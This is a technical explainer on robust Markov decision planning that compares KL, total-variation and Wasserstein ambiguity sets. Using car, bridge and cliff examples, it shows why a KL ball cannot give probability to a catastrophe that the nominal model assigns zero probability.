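# KL, total-variation and Wasserstein ambiguity sets in robust planning: which can price a catastrophe that the nominal model gives zero probability

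## What does a robust planner do, and what does it mean to price an outcome?

Robust planning chooses a sequence of actions when the estimate of where those actions lead may be wrong. The planner considers a set of models around its best estimate and picks the plan that does best under its worst-case model in the set. The method comes from operations research and is now also used in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning concerned with learning to act from rewards. How much protection it gives depends on which models are in the set, and that depends on how the planner measures the distance between models.

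### Planning with one model

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance that $s'$ comes next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the planner can expect from there on, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks later rewards.

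The owner of an old car decides each month whether to drive on or to pay 60 for a service first. Next month the car either runs or has broken down. From her records, she estimates the chance of a breakdown at 10% if she drives on and 2% after a service. Suppose that, without discounting, starting next month with a running car is worth 1,000 to her and starting with a broken one is worth 400. Driving on is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 400 = 940. Paying for the service is worth −60 + 0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 400 = 928, so she drives on.

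That calculation is one backup, a step of dynamic programming that computes the values of this month's states from the values of next month's. A planner finds the best policy for the model by repeating the backup over all states until the values stop changing.

The decision depends on a margin of only 12. If the true chance of a breakdown were 13%, driving on would be worth 922 and the service would be the better choice. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, complained that planners ordinarily treat estimated transition probabilities as the truth, although the best policy can be quite sensitive to small changes in them.

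### Planning against a set of models

A robust planner still begins with a best single estimate, the nominal model, written $P$ from here on. Around it the planner draws an ambiguity set, the set of distributions against which it wants protection. The sets that matter here are balls: all distributions $Q$ over next states whose distance from $P$ is at most some radius $\varepsilon$. An imagined opponent, the adversary, then picks the distribution in the ball that is worst for the planner. Writing $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ for the ball around $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$, the robust backup is

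$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} Q(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

The robust backup differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum, which replaces the average of next month's values under $P$ with the lowest average under any distribution in the ball.

Suppose the car's owner has only a few months of records for driving unserviced, while the garage has years of records for serviced cars. She lets the adversary shift up to 0.10 of probability towards a breakdown in the first case and up to 0.02 in the second. Driving on is now worth 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 400 = 880 and the service −60 + 0.96 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 400 = 916, so she books the service. The same shift for both would have lowered both values equally and left the ranking unchanged, because caution changes a decision only when it lowers the actions' values by different amounts. *Robust Markov Decision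 Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) motivates the whole subject with the standard idea of letting the radius depend on the number of observations.

If the true model lies in the ambiguity set, a robust plan's true expected return is at least its worst-case value. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build the set from an observation history so that it contains the true transition probabilities with a chosen probability $1-\beta$. The worst-case value is then a lower bound on the true expected return with probability at least $1-\beta$. The guarantee does not cover models outside the set.

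The formula above gives the adversary a separate choice, with a fresh radius, for every state and action. Such an ambiguity set is called rectangular because it is a product of small sets, one per state and action, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Iyengar reads this as an independence assumption, since the adversary's choice in one place never limits its later choices. This assumption can be unrealistic. A hard winter makes breakdowns more likely whether or not the car has been serviced, but a rectangular set lets the adversary assume frost for one action and mild weather for the other, and then frost again every month. A weaker version of the assumption makes the adversary commit to probabilities for all the actions in a state before it sees which one the planner takes. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, note that this version generally gives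 less conservative plans.

Researchers accept rectangularity because robust planning is much harder to compute without it. For general ambiguity sets, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so in practice no known method does it efficiently on large problems. With rectangular sets, the robust backup works much like the ordinary one, and repeating it converges to the right values.

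Ou and Bi trace robust planning to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, after which most authors confined the transition probabilities to a region bounded by linear inequalities. Those regions were hard to compute with, and they represented statistical error so poorly that plans were too cautious. Iyengar and the team of Nilim and El Ghaoui independently reached similar versions of the modern formulation, which they published in two journal papers in 2005. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem added one of the hardness proofs for the non-rectangular case in a paper that appeared in final form in 2013. Nilim and El Ghaoui had already used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to bound the uncertainty by 2003, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and found that robustness then required practically no extra computation. That may be part of why the divergence became such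 a common choice.

### Three ways to measure the distance

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. A distribution $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ if every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$, which means that the support of $Q$ lies inside the support of $P$.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $Q$ from $P$ averages, under $Q$, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

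$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{x} Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Terms with $Q(x)=0$ count as zero. The formula applies when $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. For every other $Q$, the divergence is infinite under the standard definition given in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024).

Suppose the chance of a breakdown is 0.1 under the nominal model $P$, and the adversary wants to raise it to 0.3 by choosing another model $Q$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.154. The order of the arguments matters, since $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ for the same pair is about 0.116. A KL ball is the set of all $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ at most the radius. Kuhn and colleagues call the ball with the arguments reversed the likelihood ambiguity set.

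Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences,

$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |Q(x)-P(x)|,$$

and it equals the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is also the largest disagreement between $Q$ and $P$ about the probability of any event. For the car it is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The shifts of 0.10 and 0.02 that the owner allowed earlier were TV radii.

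The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ also counts the probability that moves, but multiplies it by how far it moves. This requires a ground metric $d(x,y)$, a distance between individual states, which somebody has to choose. Kuhn and colleagues explain it with two piles of sand: the distance is the least total work needed to reshape one pile into the other. If $m(x,y)$ is the amount moved from $x$ to $y$, then

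$$W_1(Q,P) = \min_{m \ge 0} \sum_{x,y} m(x,y)\,d(x,y),$$

where the amounts leaving each $x$ (including what stays put) must add up to $P(x)$ and the amounts arriving at each $y$ to $Q(y)$. With only two states at distance $D$ there is just one sensible way to move the sand, and $W_1$ is $D$ times the change in probability. If the owner measures the gap between a running and a broken car by the five days it spends in the garage, the distance is 5 × 0.2 = 1.

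A radius is meaningful only relative to a particular distance. At a radius of 0.16, the distribution with a 30% chance of breakdown is inside the KL ball but outside the TV and Wasserstein balls. If the owner measures garage time in months, however, $W_1$ drops to about 0.03 and the distribution is well inside the Wasserstein ball.

### Where a zero comes from

The owner's list could also include a third state, in which the brakes fail on a hill. She knows this can happen to cars, but her nominal model gives it probability exactly zero. Such an outcome has zero nominal mass. It is in the state space, so the planner can assign it a value, but it lies outside the support of the nominal model.

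The most common reason a nominal model gives a possible outcome zero probability is a short record. The standard empirical estimate, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses for robust planning, draws $N$ next states for each state and action and sets the probability of each one to its count divided by $N$. Any state that is never drawn gets probability zero. If the brakes fail with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 per month, forty months of records will contain no failure with probability 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%. The estimated chance of failure is then exactly zero, as it would be if failure were impossible.

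More data would eventually correct that zero, but more runs cannot correct a zero that comes from a simulator whose physics does not include brake failure. A designer may also set the zero by hand, judging that a transition cannot happen or is not worth modelling.

An agent's beliefs can also lead the nominal model to give an outcome zero probability. In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) consider an agent that must cross a bridge without knowing whether its opponent is benign or adversarial. If it sprints, it reaches the goal in the benign case and falls in the adversarial one. The nominal model averages the two cases, weighted by the agent's belief, so if the agent is 85% sure the opponent is benign, the probability of falling is 0.15. This probability shrinks as the agent grows surer and reaches zero only at complete certainty. With more types of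 opponent, an outcome has zero nominal probability exactly when every type the agent still considers possible gives it zero probability. Once the agent has ruled out a type completely, updating by Bayes' rule keeps that type's probability at zero.

The evidence behind these zeros varies greatly in strength. Forty months without an incident is weak evidence that the brakes are good, and a sound mechanical argument might be strong evidence, but the nominal model assigns a probability of zero in both cases. Only the ambiguity set can reflect this difference in the robust backup.

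None of the balls can give probability to an outcome that is missing from the state space, because they contain only distributions over the listed states.

### The price of an outcome

Ganguly and Křetínský speak of an adversary being able, or unable, to "price" a catastrophe. One can make this precise by comparing two worst cases. In the first the adversary may use the whole ambiguity set. In the second it may use only those distributions that give the outcome $x$ no more probability than the nominal model does. The price of $x$ is the gap between them:

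$$\text{price}(x) = \min_{\substack{Q \in \mathcal{U}\\ Q(x) \le P(x)}} \mathbb{E}_Q[V] \;-\; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[V].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_Q[V]$ is the average next-state value under $Q$. The price is never negative, because the second minimum runs over a larger set. For an outcome with zero nominal mass, the restriction in the first minimum means that $Q(x)=0$.

In the car example with two states, a breakdown after driving on has a price of 940 − 880 = 60. A fall in the bridge example has a higher price. The reward is −1 for sprinting, 100 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for falling, so at 85% confidence the nominal value of a sprint is −66. Ganguly and Křetínský use a Wasserstein ball whose radius grows with the agent's uncertainty. At this belief the radius is about 0.42 and the two end states are a distance of 1 apart, so the adversary can raise the chance of a fall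 from 0.15 to about 0.57. This lowers the sprint's value to −531, so the price of the fall is about 465.

The price of an outcome depends on how much probability the adversary can move to it and how much value each unit of probability loses in the move. Suppose the running car is worth 1,000, brake failure is worth −50,000, and the ambiguity set allows the adversary only to move 0.01 of probability from the first to the second. The price is 0.01 × 51,000 = 510, easily enough to send the owner to the garage. Now suppose no distribution in the set gives brake failure any probability. The price is then zero whatever value she assigns to brake failure, even −50 million, and the backup returns the same number as if she had never listed it.

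The price of an outcome is what the planner loses. The part of the radius that the adversary uses to put probability on the outcome is better called the "charge", since the two are easy to confuse. A high charge tends to mean a low price, because the adversary can put less probability on the outcome before the radius runs out.

KL, total-variation and Wasserstein distances measure a shift in probability away from the nominal model differently. We can compare them on a catastrophe that is in the state space but has zero nominal probability, such as the five-state cliff transition that Ganguly and Křetínský use as a test, by asking which ambiguity sets contain a distribution that reaches it and how far the worst-case value then falls.

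## What does each adversary do to a transition next to a cliff?

Ganguly and Křetínský test the three distances on a single transition with five possible next states, one of which is a fall from a cliff. The nominal model gives the fall zero probability, and the nominal value of the transition is 57.5. Each adversary picks the worst distribution within a radius of 0.25 around the nominal model, measured in its own distance. The test involves no choice of action and no later steps, so it isolates the minimum inside the robust backup.

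| | Wasserstein | Total variation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | −345.0 | −217.5 | −3.4 |
| Probability moved onto the catastrophe | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |

Ganguly and Křetínský report these results but not the values, probabilities and distances behind them. The reconstructed inputs below reproduce every figure in the table.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
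| Value | 100 | 50 | 0 | −200 | −1,000 |
| Nominal probability | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The distance between states $i$ and $j$ is $|i-j|/4$, so neighbours are 0.25 apart and states 1 and 5 are 1 apart. If the states are positions on a path, state 1 is well away from the cliff edge, state 4 is a bad stumble right beside it, and state 5 is the fall. The nominal value is 0.50 × 100 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × (−200) = 57.5.

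The published figures support some of these inputs better than others. The TV adversary lowers the value by 275 by moving 0.25 of probability. That is 1,100 per unit of probability, which matches the gap between reaching the goal (100) and falling (−1,000) in the same paper's bridge example. The intermediate values and probabilities are less well supported, and other inputs might fit as well. The steps worked out below are therefore part of the reconstruction, even where the totals match the paper.

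### Total variation: from the best state to the worst

A TV ball charges the same for each unit of probability moved, however far it goes. The adversary only has to find the largest drop in value, which is the 1,100 between state 1 and state 5. It takes the permitted 0.25 from state 1 and puts all of it on the catastrophe:

$$57.5 - 0.25 \times 1{,}100 = -217.5.$$

The resulting distribution is (0.25, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05, 0.25). The probabilities of states 2, 3 and 4 are unchanged. With a radius above 0.50, the adversary would have taken all the probability from state 1 and then some from state 2, the next best.

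Many papers bound the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation, so a result can be off by a factor of two if the two are confused. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) bounds that sum by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the TV radius. The 0.25 in the cliff test must be a TV radius, because the published result puts probability 0.25 on the catastrophe. If it were a bound on the sum, the adversary could move only 0.125 and the worst case would be −80.

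### Wasserstein: the most loss per unit of distance

The Wasserstein adversary has a budget of 0.25, measured as probability times distance, and looks for the moves that reduce value most per unit of budget. The calculation for moves onto the catastrophe is below.

| From state | Loss per unit of probability | Distance | Loss per unit of budget | Probability moved | Budget used | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
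| 4 | 800 | 0.25 | 3,200 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 40 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,050 | 0.75 | 1,400 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 262.5 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 1.00 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.40 | 0.2500 | 402.5 |

The adversary first moves all of state 4's 0.05 probability to the catastrophe, because state 4 is next to the cliff and moving its probability there lowers the value most per unit of budget. It then moves all of state 3's probability there. It uses the remaining 0.1875 of budget to move 0.25 from state 2, a distance of 0.75. The resulting distribution is (0.50, 0.10, 0, 0, 0.40), and the worst-case value is 57.5 − 402.5 = −345.0. The adversary never uses moves that stop short of the catastrophe, since the best of them, from state 3 to state 4, lowers the value by only 800 per unit of budget.

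The two adversaries that reach the catastrophe take their probability from different places. The total-variation adversary takes all of it from state 1, which has the highest value. The Wasserstein adversary takes none from state 1, because it would have to move that probability the whole length of the path. It can put more probability on the catastrophe because most of what it moves starts closer to the edge.

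Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, give a small power-system planning example that follows the same rule. Demand is 1, 1.5 or 2 on normal days and 4 in an extreme event, which has a nominal probability of 1%. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.15, the adversary can move 0.075 of probability from the nearest normal level, 2, to 4, which uses the whole budget and raises the probability of the extreme event to 8.5%. Shen and colleagues treat this as a fault. The robust planner adds 1.5 units of generating capacity, the most the problem allows, while the nominal planner adds 0.5. Their extreme event has some nominal probability, whereas in the cliff example the Wasserstein adversary raises the probability of the catastrophe from zero to 40%.

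### KL: reweighting what is already there

A KL adversary does not move probability along a path. It multiplies each state's nominal probability by a factor that grows as the state's value falls, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, a companion paper, write this worst case for losses. In terms of values it is

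$$Q(s) \propto P(s)\, e^{-V(s)/\eta},$$

where the temperature $\eta$ controls how strongly the adversary favours bad states. A high temperature leaves the nominal model almost unchanged, and a low one piles probability onto the worst state that has any. The adversary lowers the temperature until the divergence reaches the radius. For the cliff that happens at about 144.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (catastrophe) |
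|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Factor $e^{-V/144}$ | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 4.01 | about 1,040 |
| Probability after rescaling | 0.313 | 0.310 | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0 |

The worst-case value is 31.3 + 15.5 + 0 − 50.2 = −3.4. The four states with positive probability contribute −0.147, −0.037, 0.028 and 0.406 to the divergence, which add up to the permitted 0.25, with the largest contribution coming from state 4.

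The KL adversary multiplies the catastrophe's probability by an enormous factor, but the nominal probability is zero, so it stays zero. The adversary still raises the chance of the stumble in state 4 from 5% to 25% and lowers the value of the transition by about 61. A planner with this ambiguity set would give a good deal of weight to stumbling at the edge but none to going over it.

### Checking that no worse distribution exists

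The hand calculations produce distributions that lie inside the balls, so the true worst cases are at least this bad. To show that they are no worse, one can use dual formulas, which turn the search over distributions into a search over a single number. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, list them for all three distances. With $\varepsilon$ for the radius, the worst-case values are

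$$\text{TV:}\quad \max_{\tau}\; \mathbb{E}_P[\min(V,\tau)] - \varepsilon\,(\tau - \min V),$$

$$W_1\text{:}\quad \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\min_{y}\,(V(y) + \lambda\, d(\cdot,y))\big] - \lambda\varepsilon,$$

$$\text{KL:}\quad \max_{\eta > 0}\; -\eta \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-V/\eta}\big] - \eta\varepsilon.$$

Each formula takes a maximum, so any trial value gives a lower bound on the worst case. For total variation, $\tau = 100$ gives the bound 57.5 − 0.25 × 1,100 = −217.5.

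For the Wasserstein ball, the right trial value is $\lambda = 1{,}400$, the reduction in expected value per unit of distance on the last move within the adversary's budget. With this λ, the adversary does best to leave probability in state 1 where it is, does equally well leaving or moving it in state 2, and does best to move it from states 3 and 4 to the catastrophe. The entries for states 3 and 4 become −1,000 + 700 = −300 and −1,000 + 350 = −650. The average is 50 + 17.5 − 30 − 32.5 = 5, and subtracting 1,400 × 0.25 leaves −345. For KL, $\eta = 144$ gives about 32.6 − 36.0 = −3.4. All three lower bounds match the values found by hand, so both are exact up to rounding.

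The TV and Wasserstein formulas contain a minimum over every state, including those the nominal model rules out. The KL formula contains only an average under the nominal model, which gives the catastrophe zero weight.

### Who can reach the catastrophe

In Ganguly and Křetínský's table, total variation puts a probability of 0.25 on the catastrophe. Yet they write in the table's caption, and repeat under a figure, that "only Wasserstein reaches the catastrophe". This is true if Wasserstein is compared only with KL, as in the discussion around the table, but wrong as a claim about all three sets. The error matters to anyone choosing a set, because total variation needs no ground metric and would be the simpler choice if reaching the catastrophe were the only criterion.

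Part of each fall in value occurs because the adversaries also make the ordinary bad states more likely. The price defined earlier excludes that part. If the catastrophe had to stay at zero probability, the TV adversary would move its 0.25 of probability from state 1 to state 4, giving a value of −17.5. The Wasserstein adversary would move all the probability in states 2 and 3 to state 4, then use the rest of its budget to move about 0.067 there from state 1, giving a value of −70.

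| | Wasserstein | Total variation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case with no probability on the catastrophe | −70.0 | −17.5 | −3.4 |
| Worst case over the whole ball | −345.0 | −217.5 | −3.4 |
| Price of the catastrophe | 275 | 200 | 0 |

We can test whether an ambiguity set accounts for the fall by making the fall worse and checking whether the worst-case value changes. If the fall were worth −10,000 instead of −1,000, the Wasserstein worst case would drop to −3,945 and the TV worst case to −2,467.5, while the KL worst case would stay at −3.4.

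In the companion paper, Ganguly and Křetínský run this kind of test on another set of five states. They raise the loss from a disaster with zero nominal probability from 50 to 1,000. Their KL-based risk measure stays exactly the same, while their Wasserstein one rises by 807.5. That is 85% of the 950 increase in the loss, so the Wasserstein adversary put an average of 0.85 of the probability on the disaster over that range. This suggests that the radius was very large.

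### Why the test cannot rank the sets by caution

Equal radii in different distances are not comparable, as the car example showed and Huang and colleagues also warn, so the three worst-case values can't be used to rank Wasserstein as the most cautious and KL as the least. The cliff example shows exactly how that ranking goes wrong.

The ground metric alone guarantees that the Wasserstein worst case is at least as low as the total-variation (TV) one. No two states on the cliff are more than 1 apart, so the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never greater than their TV distance, and the TV ball of radius 0.25 lies inside the Wasserstein ball of the same radius. If neighbouring states were 1 apart instead of 0.25, that radius would let the adversary empty only states 3 and 4, and the Wasserstein worst case would be −82.5, well above the TV figure. Raising the TV radius to about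 0.366 would also close the gap, because the TV worst case would then match the Wasserstein figure of −345.

A KL set can give a more pessimistic value than a set that allows the catastrophe. With a TV radius of 0.05, the adversary puts 5% probability on the fall, and the worst-case value is 57.5 − 55 = 2.5. The KL adversary lowers the value further, to −3.4, while leaving the fall at zero probability.

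The Wasserstein worst case is 402.5 below the nominal value and the KL worst case is 60.9 below it, so the Wasserstein fall is between six and seven times as large. The paper also describes the Wasserstein worst case as two orders of magnitude lower than the KL one, but the ratio of −345 to −3.4 is about 100 only because −3.4 is close to zero. Adding 100 to the value of every state would leave the problem unchanged and turn the two figures into −245 and 96.6.

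A fairer comparison would first set the radii by a common rule. Shen and colleagues do this for a Wasserstein set and a mixed Wasserstein–KL set. They draw repeated samples from the nominal distribution, measure each sample's distance from it under each set's measure, and set each radius at the 95th percentile of those distances. The cliff test does not calibrate its radii this way. It also has only one action, so it cannot show whether any of the three worst cases would change a decision.

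One can still convert a KL radius into a Wasserstein radius. In the companion paper, Ganguly and Křetínský combine two standard inequalities to show that a KL ball of radius $\rho$ fits inside a Wasserstein ball of radius $D\sqrt{\rho/2}$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two states. For the cliff, a Wasserstein ball of radius about 0.354 contains the KL ball of radius 0.25. No conversion exists in the other direction, because every Wasserstein ball here with a positive radius contains distributions that give the fall a small probability, and no KL ball contains those distributions.

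Enlarging the KL ball does not close that gap. The value falls to −200 at a radius of ln 20 (about 3.0), where the adversary can put all the probability on state 4, and does not fall further at any larger radius.

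## Why can a KL ball never reach an outcome with zero nominal probability?

The KL adversary in the cliff example could only rescale nominal probabilities, so the probability of a fall stayed at zero. To prove this for every KL ball, we examine one term of the divergence and check that the other terms cannot cancel it.

### The term that goes to infinity

If the adversary puts probability $q$ on the fall and the nominal model gives it probability $p$, the fall contributes $q \ln(q/p)$ to the divergence. With $q$ fixed at 0.01, the contribution is 0.023 when $p$ is $10^{-3}$, 0.092 at $10^{-6}$, 0.230 at $10^{-12}$ and 2.26 at $10^{-100}$. It grows slowly but without limit as $p$ shrinks, because each halving of $p$ adds $q \ln 2$.

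Other terms can be negative, as they were for the two best states on the cliff. Together, though, they can never be less than $(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$, which is their total when the adversary scales all the other states by the same factor. That quantity is at least $(1-q)\ln(1-q)$, which never falls below $-1/e$, or about −0.37. So

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \;\ge\; q \ln\frac{q}{p} - 0.37.$$

For any fixed $q$ above zero, the right-hand side goes to infinity as $p$ goes to zero, so the infinite value that the standard definition assigns at $p=0$ is the limit of the finite cases. Any distribution that gives the fall positive probability therefore lies outside every KL ball of finite radius. Every member of a KL ball is absolutely continuous with respect to the nominal model. Hu and Hong state this condition when they define the ball in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally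 Robust Optimization*.

The adversary can still take probability away completely. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, show that removing an outcome of nominal probability $p$ uses up exactly $-\ln(1-p)$ of the radius. On the cliff, ruling out the stumble in state 4 would use 0.051, and ruling out state 1, which holds half the nominal probability, would use 0.69. A KL adversary can thus treat a possible outcome as impossible at a modest charge, but no charge lets it do the reverse. (The likelihood ball, with the arguments the other way round, behaves differently.)

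### How the fall drops out of the dual

The dual formula for the KL worst case, used earlier to check the cliff figures, follows from a short argument. For a temperature $\eta > 0$, let $P_\eta$ be the reweighted distribution proportional to $P(s)e^{-V(s)/\eta}$. Writing out the divergence of any $Q$ from $P_\eta$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\eta) = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[V]}{\eta} + \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-V/\eta}\big].$$

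A divergence is never negative. Rearranging, and using the fact that $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ inside the ball, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] \;\ge\; -\eta \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-V/\eta}\big] - \eta\varepsilon .$$

This holds for every $Q$ in the ball and every temperature. The two sides are equal when $Q = P_\eta$ and the temperature puts $P_\eta$ on the edge of the ball, so the best lower bound equals the worst case.

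Only the nominal expectation depends on the values of the states. For the cliff it is

$$0.50\,e^{-100/\eta} + 0.35\,e^{-50/\eta} + 0.10 + 0.05\,e^{200/\eta} + 0 \times e^{1000/\eta}.$$

The last term, for the fall, is zero at every temperature.

Hu and Hong derive the same formula, written for losses, by optimising over the likelihood ratio $Q/P$. Their derivation also covers continuous distributions, for which the worst case has the same support as the nominal model whenever the optimal temperature is positive. A planner can estimate the nominal expectation by sampling from the nominal model, but those samples will never include the fall.

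### What a larger radius can and cannot do

A larger radius lets the KL adversary put more probability on bad outcomes that the nominal model already allows. On the cliff, the worst-case value is about −83 at a radius of 1 and about −153 at a radius of 2, and it reaches its limit of −200 at a radius of ln 20.

The 20 comes from the worst supported state's nominal probability of 1 in 20. Putting all the probability on a state with nominal probability $p$ gives a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$. Hu and Hong prove that, in general, the worst case equals the worst supported value once the radius is at least $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the nominal probability of that value. Wang and Atia add that the ball contains every distribution on the support once the radius reaches $\ln(1/p)$ for the least likely supported state. On the cliff, the worst supported state is also the least likely, so both happen at $\ln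 20 \approx 2.996$, and a planner with a radius of 3 is already as cautious as KL can make it.

The extreme case is a deterministic transition, in which the nominal model gives one next state probability 1. Any other distribution gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under the nominal model, so a KL ball of any finite radius contains only the nominal distribution. If all of a simulator's transitions are deterministic, planning with a KL ball therefore produces the same plan as non-robust planning.

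Having too little data can also give a possible outcome zero nominal probability. If an agent has tried an action only once, the empirical estimate assigns probability 1 to the next state it saw and 0 to every other state. A planner most needs protection here, but the usual remedy for having few observations, a larger radius, doesn't help because a KL ball of any radius still excludes those other states. The car's owner would have the same problem if all forty months of her records showed a running car. Her KL ball would exclude ordinary breakdowns as well as brake failure, while a TV radius of 0.10 would still allow a 10% chance of either.

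Unless all the observations are the same, the KL ball around an empirical distribution also contains reweightings of the observed values, as in the cliff example. Xu and Burer (2017), in *A Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Bound on the Expected Optimal Value*, overstate the restriction when they write that the ball contains only the empirical distribution.

### Risk measures have the same blind spot

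One might try to avoid the problem by leaving ambiguity sets alone and using a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of outcomes into a single cautious score. Some common risk measures are KL balls in another form. The entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) at level $\alpha$, written for values instead of losses, is

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(V) = \sup_{\eta>0}\Big\{-\eta \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-V/\eta}\big] + \eta \ln \alpha\Big\}.$$

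This is the KL dual with $\varepsilon = -\ln\alpha$, so choosing a level is the same as choosing a radius. The cliff's radius of 0.25 corresponds to a level of about 0.78, and the 5% level corresponds to a radius of ln 20. EVaR at 5% on the cliff is therefore exactly −200. Ganguly and Křetínský use this equivalence to motivate their framework, since it lets them express how cautious to be as the size of the ambiguity set. They then switch to a Wasserstein ball because a KL ball can't give positive probability to a catastrophe that has zero nominal probability.

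Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\lambda$ is the average over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes. On the cliff, the worst quarter consists of the 5% chance of −200, the 10% chance of 0 and a further 10% from state 2, so CVaR at 25% is −20. At 5% it is −200, and it stays there at smaller levels. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the matching ambiguity set, in which the adversary may raise each outcome's probability to at most $1/\lambda$ times its nominal value. An outcome with zero nominal probability therefore keeps probability zero.

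More generally, making the fall worse does not change the nominal distribution of values, so any risk measure that uses only this distribution gives the same score before and after. This applies to both measures, the variance, every quantile, and even the "worst case" in the sense of the lowest value with positive nominal probability.

The argument does not apply to every coherent risk measure. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, these measures correspond to worst-case expectations over sets of distributions, and a Wasserstein ball is one such set. The worst-case expectation over a Wasserstein ball depends on the list of states and the ground metric as well as the nominal distribution of values.

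Ganguly and Křetínský prove that, with two outcomes a distance $D$ apart, the Wasserstein worst case equals a CVaR with tail level $q/(q+\varepsilon/D)$, where $q$ is the nominal probability of the bad outcome. Their proof requires $q$ to be positive, so the result is not a counterexample. As $q$ shrinks, the matching tail level shrinks towards zero. At $q=0$ no level matches, because CVaR returns the good outcome's value at every level, while the Wasserstein worst case is lower by $\varepsilon/D$ times the gap between the two values.

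### Just above zero

The KL adversary can raise the catastrophe's probability whenever its nominal probability $p$ is positive. With a radius of $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it can raise $10^{-3}$ to about 7.4%, $10^{-6}$ to 2.7% and $10^{-12}$ to 1.1%. For small $p$ the reachable probability falls roughly like $\varepsilon/\ln(1/p)$, though this approximation is too low by a factor of two at $10^{-3}$ and by a fifth at $10^{-12}$. Reducing $p$ by a factor of a billion, from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-12}$, reduces the reachable probability by a factor of less than seven. The reachable probability goes continuously to zero as $p$ does, but its slope at $p = 0$ is infinite.

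Ganguly and Křetínský write that the KL adversary loses the ability to model the catastrophe precisely when the agent grows confident. At a fixed radius, the adversary loses that ability only when the agent is completely certain that the catastrophe won't happen. If the agent is 99.9999% confident, the adversary can still give the catastrophe a probability of 2.7%.

It also suggests a simple fix, which is to give every listed outcome a small minimum probability, or floor, in the nominal model. The table shows this fix applied to the cliff at a radius of 0.25, with the probabilities of the other four states scaled down slightly so that all five sum to 1.

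| Floor on the fall | Most probability the adversary can put there | Price if the fall is worth −1,000 | Price if the fall is worth −10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 7.4% | 28 | 678 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2.7% | 0.18 | 214 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 1.1% | below 0.000001 | 59 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the floor, the fall affects the robust value again, but the effects in the −1,000 column shrink much faster than the reachable probabilities do. This is because the adversary can use its limited radius to make other bad outcomes more likely instead. With a floor of $10^{-6}$ and a fall worth −1,000, it does better by making the stumble in state 4 more likely. The temperature is then about 146, and the fall's probability grows by a factor of about 1,200, to only 0.12%. If the fall is worth −10,000, the adversary concentrates on the fall and raises its probability nearly to the 2.7% maximum. The reachable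 probability is therefore a poor guide to a catastrophe's effect on the robust value unless the catastrophe is far worse than every other outcome.

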